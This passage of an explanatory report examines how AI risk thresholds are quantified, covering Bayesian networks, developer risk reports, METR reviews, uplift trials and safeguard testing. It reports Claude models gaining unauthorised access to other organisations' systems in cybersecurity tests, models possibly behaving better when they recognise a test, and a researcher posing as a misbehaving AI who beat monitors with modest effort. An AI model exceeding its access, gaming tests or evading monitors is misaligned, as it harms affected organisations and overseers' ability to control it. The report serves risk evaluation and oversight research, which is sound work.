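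The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. This is reasonable for deciding when safeguards become necessary, but it means the totals don't show whether a particular set of safeguards is enough. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

### A Bayesian network for cyber thresholds

In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended modelling risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. A table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. SaferAI also represents its attacks as Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley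 proposal is broader. It gives more weight to defences and ends in a node for the threshold itself, which could have states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable".

Their case study is phishing. They cite an experiment in which a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click on a link, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, a language model used as a filter caught about 97% of malicious emails. Suppose that half of companies use such a filter. The click rate for AI-written emails would then be

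0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.54 ≈ 0.28.

If 90% of companies used the filter, the rate would be about 7%. The risk would fall by three-quarters even though the attackers' AI was just as capable, so a capability threshold for persuasive writing would not reflect the change. The 97% figure may not hold once attackers start testing their emails against the filter.

Analysts can also use a network to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. If half of all phishing emails are AI-written and the same filters apply to both kinds, the chance that a successful one was AI-written is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. Analysts can use the same reasoning to revise the network as incidents occur. They can also vary one input at a time to see which inputs could raise the risk above the limit.

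The main difficulty is filling in the probability tables. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) probabilities, and experts would have to supply many of them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities, a step the derivation requires. Their phishing network is an illustration, and they don't propose a definitive threshold. Their sample threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they admit that it shares some of the vagueness they criticise in company frameworks.

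A few companies have used units that would fit into such a network more easily. Magic, an AI developer, includes in its cyber threshold a tenfold cut in a malicious expert's cost of finding unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this measure.

### Probabilistic risk assessment in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the nuclear industry's methods but place risks in bands instead of calculating a single probability. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, the method's main purpose is to cover hazards systematically. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect.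 They consider harm from both incompetence, such as bad medical advice, and competence, such as good advice on weapons. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. They combine the resulting bands in a report card, which also records the assumptions behind them.

This is a good way to find scenarios nobody has thought to model, and a band reflects the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places. But bands become very wide when an analyst multiplies them. If a path has three steps and each probability could lie anywhere within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. That is often too wide to test against a limit, though an analyst can still use the bands to decide easier cases.

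### Validation, missing scenarios and dependence

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI risks, and Jackson and colleagues report that even potential precursors are poorly documented. Waiting for enough events to validate AI risk models would defeat their purpose.

The workshop's participants suggested two partial substitutes. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, and they can check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Either check can reveal an unstable model, but stable results can still be wrong, as with repeated earthquake studies.

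Testing individual steps is more informative. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, novices with AI succeeded only about a fifth as often as the median forecaster had expected, so a risk model that used the forecast would need to cut its total for that path by a factor of about five. But such experiments can't measure the number of attackers or their intentions, and those inputs may matter more.

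Missing scenarios are a more serious problem for thresholds. Many current methods cover only part of what could go wrong, so participants thought the totals may in effect be lower bounds, which can't show that a risk is acceptable. Suppose that, in the example with 10 attempts per year, the analyst overlooked a second route to the same harm, with another 10 attempts and the same success rates. The threshold should then be about 0.15%, not 0.2%, and an AI model between the two would be released without the safeguards it needed.

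Dependence between inputs can also distort the total. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current risk models treat the inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

Suppose an attack has three stages, and analysts can't tell whether an AI model is strong, giving a 90% chance of success at each stage, or weak, giving 10%. If the two are equally likely, the average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

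(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365,

or nearly three times as high. SaferAI's models capture part of this effect, because they link the stages to benchmark scores and take all the inputs in each simulation from one expert. Modelling every relationship would require still more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in those could defeat the purpose.

### Ranking safeguards when the totals are wrong

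The workshop report defends risk models by arguing that two of them can give very different totals and still rank two safeguards in the same order. Murray and colleagues similarly think their results can help defenders set priorities, even though the exact figures aren't ready for use in decisions.

This is convincing for safeguards that act on the same attack. If a filter halves the chance of success at one stage and staff training reduces it by 30% at another, the filter reduces the risk more, whether there are 10 attackers or 10,000. The unknown number of attackers multiplies both results, so it cancels out, as the infection rate did in Gryphon's comparison of virus strains. Analysts still need good estimates of how well each safeguard works, and the comparison holds only if an attacker blocked at one stage cannot easily switch to another route.

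Rankings across different attacks are much less reliable. Suppose a model estimates the yearly damage from ransomware at $100 million and from espionage at $50 million. A safeguard that halves the ransomware risk would save $50 million, and one that removes 80% of the espionage risk would save $40 million. If the model has underestimated espionage by a factor of three, the second safeguard would save $120 million and should come first. Errors of that size are quite possible, because human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on a single scenario.

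Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they rely on the same benchmarks, the same incident reports or the same few experts. Jackson and colleagues favour using several models with different assumptions, partly because differences in the results would show which assumptions matter most.

A reliable ranking of safeguards would help a company decide which one to build next. But even after adopting the best one, it would still need an estimate of the total remaining risk to decide whether that risk is below the company's limit.

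## Outside reviews of developers' risk claims

Anthropic has no reliable estimate of total risk to compare with a limit, so it describes the remaining risk from its models in words. Its policy has required regular risk reports since February 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them. METR's staff saw unpublished evidence, yet they sometimes agreed with a conclusion but didn't think Anthropic had shown it to be true.

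### Four ratings without numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic rated four threats:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and rapidly speeds up progress | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
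| Better-resourced groups make new types of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's summary of its findings gives no probability for any of these ratings. A footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic uses this phrase to explain which kinds of sabotage it worries about, not to state how likely they are.

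The missing numbers matter because Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". One reader might take "very low" to mean a 0.01% chance, and another 1%. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, that is the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. Benefits that outweigh 1,000 expected deaths may not outweigh 100,000.

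The wording of the risk ratings also varies within and between documents. The February table rates the risk from automated research "very low", but the section on that risk calls it "low for the time being". In August Anthropic called it "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, treats this rating as unchanged, which is correct relative to the February section but not the February table.

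### A survey of 16 employees

In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, because it couldn't easily replace even an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer help to show this because they were "saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure any further ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

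METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 people who each put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.
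- Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic singled out these five for follow-up. If any of the others had misread the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic would probably not have found out.
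- One of the five never directly answered the question. As METR (2026) explains in the summary of its original review, Anthropic counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the framing might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

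METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, because its randomised trials had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

The argument would have been incomplete even with a better survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but METR wanted evidence that dangerous automation would reach AI research before fields such as biology. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

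METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

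METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own evaluations and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. If METR had had only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, because people would probably notice if a model could replace whole research teams. But most of it became available only after Anthropic had released the model, and a developer that has to meet an acceptance criterion before release can't use evidence that arrives afterward.

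### What uneventful weeks can show

METR was more satisfied with Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the models deployed that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". They examined nine pathways by which a model's actions might contribute to a later catastrophe, and made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

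METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the first of these claims and mostly agrees with the other two. METR's main objection was that the model might reason in misaligned ways without spelling this out, and that Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR still judged the evidence strong enough to support the overall conclusion about the risk, which the review describes as "low" in some places and "very low" in others.

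The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions and told readers that the redactions were reasonable, which the public couldn't have checked.

For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It would have been less confident in that conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

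A few weeks without a catastrophe reveal almost nothing about a yearly probability of one in 10,000. They are better evidence against frequent misbehaviour, provided that someone would notice it. But serious incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before METR's review, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

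Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found the other three cases but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The January incident happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But the incident shows that "no known incidents" may partly reflect how thoroughly a company has looked.

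### Adding and multiplying words

In its second report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report covers models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic explains in a later system card that the higher rating reflects its increased uncertainty after these incidents in cybersecurity tests.

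The August argument about misalignment has a more mathematical form than the earlier ones. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and considers eight pathways to such harm. For misalignment that arises without anyone intending it, the risk is

*R* = Σᵢ *Pᵢ* × *Hᵢ* × *Uᵢ*,

where *Pᵢ* is the probability that misalignment of type *i* occurs, *Hᵢ* is the expected harm if it does, and *Uᵢ* is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes three types. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a broad range of a model's inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

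| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is low.

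*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the formula an "accounting identity". It is true by definition, but calculating the total requires a value for every term.

Suppose that two readers accept Anthropic's wording for pervasive misalignment and replace the words with numbers. The figures are invented.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Such misalignment exists ("very unlikely") | 0.1% | 5% |
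| It would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | 10% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it (success is "somewhat likely") | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe | About 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 80 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 400, although both readers stayed fairly close to the words' usual meanings. Reader B's 5% would count as "very unlikely" even on the IPCC's scale. If the limit were one in 10,000, the model would pass by Reader A's calculation but fail by Reader B's.

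Verbal ratings are also hard to add up. Nine pathways that each have a "low" risk don't necessarily have a low total risk. If "low" means below 0.1%, the total is below 0.9%, but if it means below 1%, the total could be almost 9%. The total is also at least as large as the largest individual risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic presented its overall rating of "low" as a cautious step up from "very low". But Anthropic had already rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", so the total couldn't have been any lower.

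Verbal ratings can be combined if each word has an agreed upper bound on probability. An analyst could multiply the bounds for each type of misalignment, then add the results to get an upper bound on the total. But each bound would have to hold assuming the earlier conditions in its product are true. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists and is still unknown, the company's checks have already missed it, so its safeguards probably won't stop the harm either.

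Many of the judgements also depend on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at concealing misaligned behaviour. If they are in fact good at it, unknown misalignment is more likely to exist and safeguards are more likely to miss it. Even a small chance of this could therefore account for most of the total risk, as with the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues discuss. "Unlikely" can easily mean a 10% chance.

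The single rating also combines the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", it attributed the change to greater uncertainty. A reader can't tell whether the company's best estimate rose or only the range around it widened. In February, Anthropic stated the two separately for new types of weapons, describing "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Climate scientists routinely use separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

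A defender of verbal ratings could argue that putting numbers on these terms would only make the total look more scientific, because nobody can measure them. Even without numbers, the breakdown shows critics which claims to dispute. Mowshowitz, for instance, accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but does not accept that a list of eight pathways is sufficient. He was initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports and now values them for disclosing information the company could have withheld. That is a good reason to publish the argument, but the overall rating is still too vague to compare with a limit.

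### Filters that were not running

One of the August disclosures concerned a safeguard that someone could have checked without estimating any probabilities. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons and rated the risk from known types of weapons "very low but not negligible". But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters had not run on contractors' traffic. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026.

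Anthropic had therefore published its February rating without knowing that part of the protection was missing. When it found the gap, it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk, but not above "low".

Someone with access to the logs could have found the problem by comparing the number of exchanges the filters had screened with the total. The 133 million unscreened exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day, so even a small random sample of contractor traffic would have revealed the gap. METR hadn't examined this part of the February report because its review covered automated research and explicitly excluded the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

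The effect on risk is much harder to estimate. Suppose that filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and that 1% of all dangerous requests come through an unfiltered channel. The share that gets past the filters is then

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%,

about twice what it would be with full coverage. If the unfiltered channel carries only one in 10,000 of the dangerous requests, the increase is about 1%. The number of unscreened exchanges doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because contractors may be much more or much less likely than other users to make such requests.

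An acceptance criterion could still require a company's filters to screen every exchange. An auditor could disprove a false claim that they did so last month, which would give the company a reason to monitor coverage itself. Full coverage wouldn't show that the filters work well enough, but filters have to be running to meet any standard.

### Access and redactions

METR has also assessed risks itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study published in May, covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might begin to operate without their developers' permission. All four companies took part.

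A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. In its June progress report, METR (2026) reports that the researcher could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. The experiment provides direct evidence about whether safeguards would fail, which Anthropic's August argument judges only qualitatively. METR's conclusion may not hold for later models that can plan more without writing anything down.

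What METR could see, and what Anthropic could keep from the public, varied between its 2026 reviews:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The public report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto | None |
| Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | None |
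| AI research acceleration, autumn | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The second row refers to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft but kept all their conclusions. An evaluator that lets a company veto publication can still be honest, but readers can't know whether the company has blocked other, less favourable reviews.

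The most thorough review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is also the one whose evidence outsiders can check least. METR explains that Anthropic redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

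METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning. METR gave a number and a range for the speed of AI progress, but described the risk of catastrophe only as "low". Data on past progress can support an estimate of speed, but nobody has comparable data for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

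METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that depends on companies for access may hesitate to offend them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed approval from its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for the reviewers it selects, and the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report. The Trust did not request a review of the August report.

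METR has also evaluated individual models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It evaluated some models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. Testing a released model can show what it can do, but an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to find out how the company uses the model internally, which safeguards are running, and whether staff have overlooked an incident.

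Even full access doesn't help much if the claim under review is vague. Anthropic's logs would show whether its filters screened all contractor traffic in a given month, but its staff and METR could both read every log and still mean different things when they call a risk "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing AI companies has moved faster than the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence, because the field can't develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine.

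## One release decision written in three forms

Suppose a company wants to offer a new AI model to the public while keeping its weights private. The model explains laboratory work well, so somebody might use it to make a biological weapon. The company and its regulator have to agree on a release criterion before testing starts. The case and its figures are invented, and the criterion could take any of these forms:

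- Probability target: "Releasing the model must add less than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people."
- Capability threshold: "In a controlled trial, novices with the model must not do significantly better at set laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. If they do, the company must add safeguards that withstand 3,000 attempts to get past them by specified methods."
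- Elicited probability: "Twenty specialists, scored on questions with known answers, will estimate the same added probability. The 90th percentile of their estimates must be below one in 10,000." The company counts this as met if at least 18 of the 20 estimates are below the limit.

An outsider who has to check the company's claim can ask four questions about each version:

1. Can anyone observe the quantity it limits?
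2. What result would show that the model failed?
3. Would a second reviewer with the same evidence reach the same verdict?
4. How could a developer pass without being safe?

### The probability target

Nobody can observe the added probability, because it is the difference between the chance of an attack with the release and the chance without it, and only one of those cases will happen. Even an attack wouldn't prove that the company had missed its target, since events with a one in 10,000 chance sometimes happen. A year without an attack is almost no evidence that the company met the target, because under the 3/*p* rule it would take about 30,000 such years to show that.

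In practice, the model would fail only if someone's estimate exceeded the limit. Reviewers with identical test results could disagree about whether it did if they expected different numbers of attacks. Even in good faith, a developer could pass an unsafe model by assuming too few attacks or overlooking a route to harm.

### How large the trial has to be

Anyone with access to a trial's records can count how many novices succeeded, but whether a difference is "significant" depends on the trial's size as well as on the model.

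Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without the model, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 20%. The chance of detecting a real effect is the trial's power. For 80% power, with a test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.20, this gives 7.85 × 0.2075 / 0.0225 ≈ 72.4, so each group needs 73 people.

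With only 20 people in each group, the power is about 31%. If one novice succeeded without the model, seven of the 20 with it would have to succeed for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. A developer could therefore improve a dangerous model's chance of passing just by running a smaller trial.

The next table shows how little a null result from a small trial proves. It assumes a reviewer who initially thinks the model is equally likely to raise the success rate to 20% or to have no effect.

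| People in each group | Power | Reviewer's remaining belief in the rise to 20% after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 42% |
| 73 | 80% | 17% |
| 120 | 95% | 5% |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, it warns against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once. If researchers test 20 outcomes and apply the common Bonferroni correction, each result must be significant at the 0.25% level. This lowers the power of the 73-person groups from 80% to about 42% for any one outcome.

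The regulator could remove the reward for small trials by reversing the burden of proof. The company would have to show that the 95% range for the model's effect lies entirely below a stated margin. A model tested in too small a trial would then usually fail. If the model has no effect, a trial needs about 75 people in each group for a good chance of ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points, and about 300 in each group to rule out a rise of five.

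### What actual trials found

Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers focus on whether an increase in people's capability creates or amplifies risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable increase in performance or output. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI makes a newcomer competent. A rise from 5% to 20% could count as uplift under one definition but not another.

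Three larger studies used different tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Active Site's laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports how novices did on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), novices wrote attack plans, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

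| Study | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6%; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices, planning only | Material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones |

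The first two studies used many of the same AI models from 2025. A developer that could choose the trial might therefore use laboratory work to pass a model that would have failed on computer tasks. Both results could be correct, since the novices may have understood the biology better with AI but still lacked the skill to do the laboratory work.

Hong's team planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group would succeed. Only 6.6% did, so the trial had about 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 17%. It had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

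The same data contain signs that AI helped. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the control group, a significant difference. Two reviewers could honestly reach opposite verdicts if the criterion didn't name the outcome that counted. The researchers avoided this by registering their main outcome before the trial began.

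In November 2026, a second team, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reanalysed one task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had credited 56 participants in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The main result hasn't changed, but the reanalysis attributes more of the failures to bad advice from the AI models and fewer to a lack of manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the null result may not apply to current models.

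Amazon's study comes closest to the invented criterion because its researchers fixed a decision rule in advance. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amount to at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when novices used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. A second reviewer who applied that rule to the ratings should get the same answer. But requiring two significant results makes it easier to miss a real effect. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, both would detect a real effect only 64% of the time.

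Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help the study had identified and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is evidence that the fixes worked on the problems Amazon had found, but training a model against one test may leave similar weaknesses elsewhere. The experts also rated plans that nobody carried out, so their estimates of success remain untested.

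*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that members of the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. If a fifth of them did so in the invented trial, the group's success rate would rise from 5% to 8%, and the trial's power would fall from 80% to about 56%. Active Site blocked AI tools on its network, and only four of the 76 people in its control group reported using them occasionally.

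Finally, a trial may finish too late to inform a release. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher on the Active Site trial notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which would cover the invented model but not one with published weights. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He stresses that the trial covered only novices and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run.

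### What clean safeguard tests show

If the novices do significantly better with the model, the release decision depends on the safeguards. Anthropic is already in a similar position. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it thought the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help people with basic training make known weapons. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model and that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

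Suppose the invented company's testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. By the 3/*p* rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would get through. The result applies only to attempts like the ones they made. If 5% of real attackers' attempts use a method the testers didn't try, and half of those succeed, the overall failure rate could be

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026,

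or 26 times the tested bound. Another 3,000 attempts with the old methods wouldn't reveal this. Attackers would also switch to the new method once they learned that it worked, and the failure rate would then approach 50%.

Safeguards can also change after the test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the filters in August 2026 so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, but a test of the earlier filters can't show how well the later ones work. The invented criterion would need a rule for when the company must repeat the test.

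The model would fail if a single attack succeeded, and two reviewers should agree on whether one had, as long as the criterion defined a dangerous answer. A developer could still get an unsafe model passed by specifying attack methods that its filters already handled well.

### The expert panel

The model fails if three or more of the 20 panellists estimate the probability at one in 10,000 or higher. A second reviewer who has the estimates will reach the same verdict by counting them, even though nobody can observe the probability itself.

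A second panel might reach a different verdict. Suppose that 15% of all qualified specialists would put the risk above the limit. The model would fail if the company asked them all, but a randomly chosen panel of 20 has about a 40% chance of including no more than two of these specialists, in which case the model would pass. Two such panels would give opposite verdicts almost half the time. A company that secretly convened three panels and published the most favourable result would have a 79% chance of passing.

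The 90th percentile also doesn't reflect how high the dissenters' estimates are. If 18 panellists say one in 100,000 and two say one in 50, the model passes, although the average estimate is about 20 times the limit. Good scores on the test questions would show only that the panellists can answer easier questions.

### Procedure, measurement and actual harm

An outsider might want to check that the company followed the agreed procedure, that it met the measured limit, or that meeting this limit keeps harm acceptably rare. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, an inspector at a biological laboratory can confirm that the required filters are installed and working without learning how often a pathogen will escape.

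| Form | Procedure followed | Measured limit met | Harm acceptably rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability target | Checkable, if the company discloses its risk model and inputs | Not checkable; a reviewer can only recalculate the estimate | True if the target is met and society accepts that level of risk |
| Trial and safeguard tests | Checkable, with the protocol and records | Checkable for the people, tasks, attacks and model version tested | Not shown; depends on who attacks, how often and by what methods |
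| Expert panel | Checkable, with every estimate and score | Checkable by calculation | Not shown; the panel may be wrong |

The last column matters because a model could pass the trial and still exceed the probability target. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed associated a rise in novices' laboratory success from 5% to 25% with a doubling of outbreak risk. Doubling a baseline of 0.3% a year would add 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 times the target.

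If the added risk is proportional to the rise in success, the target allows a rise of only about 0.7 percentage points. Detecting a rise that small with 80% power would take about 18,000 people in each group. The forecasters may be wrong, and they were considering AI in general, so a single model might add much less risk. Still, under this conversion, the affordable trial and the probability target seem to allow very different amounts of risk, even though both sound strict.

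### What experts want from a limit

Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI published the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in August 2025. It asked 166 experts about 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, account for uncertainty and remain useful as AI changes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them and governments should be able to enforce them. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but doesn't list this among the points of general agreement.

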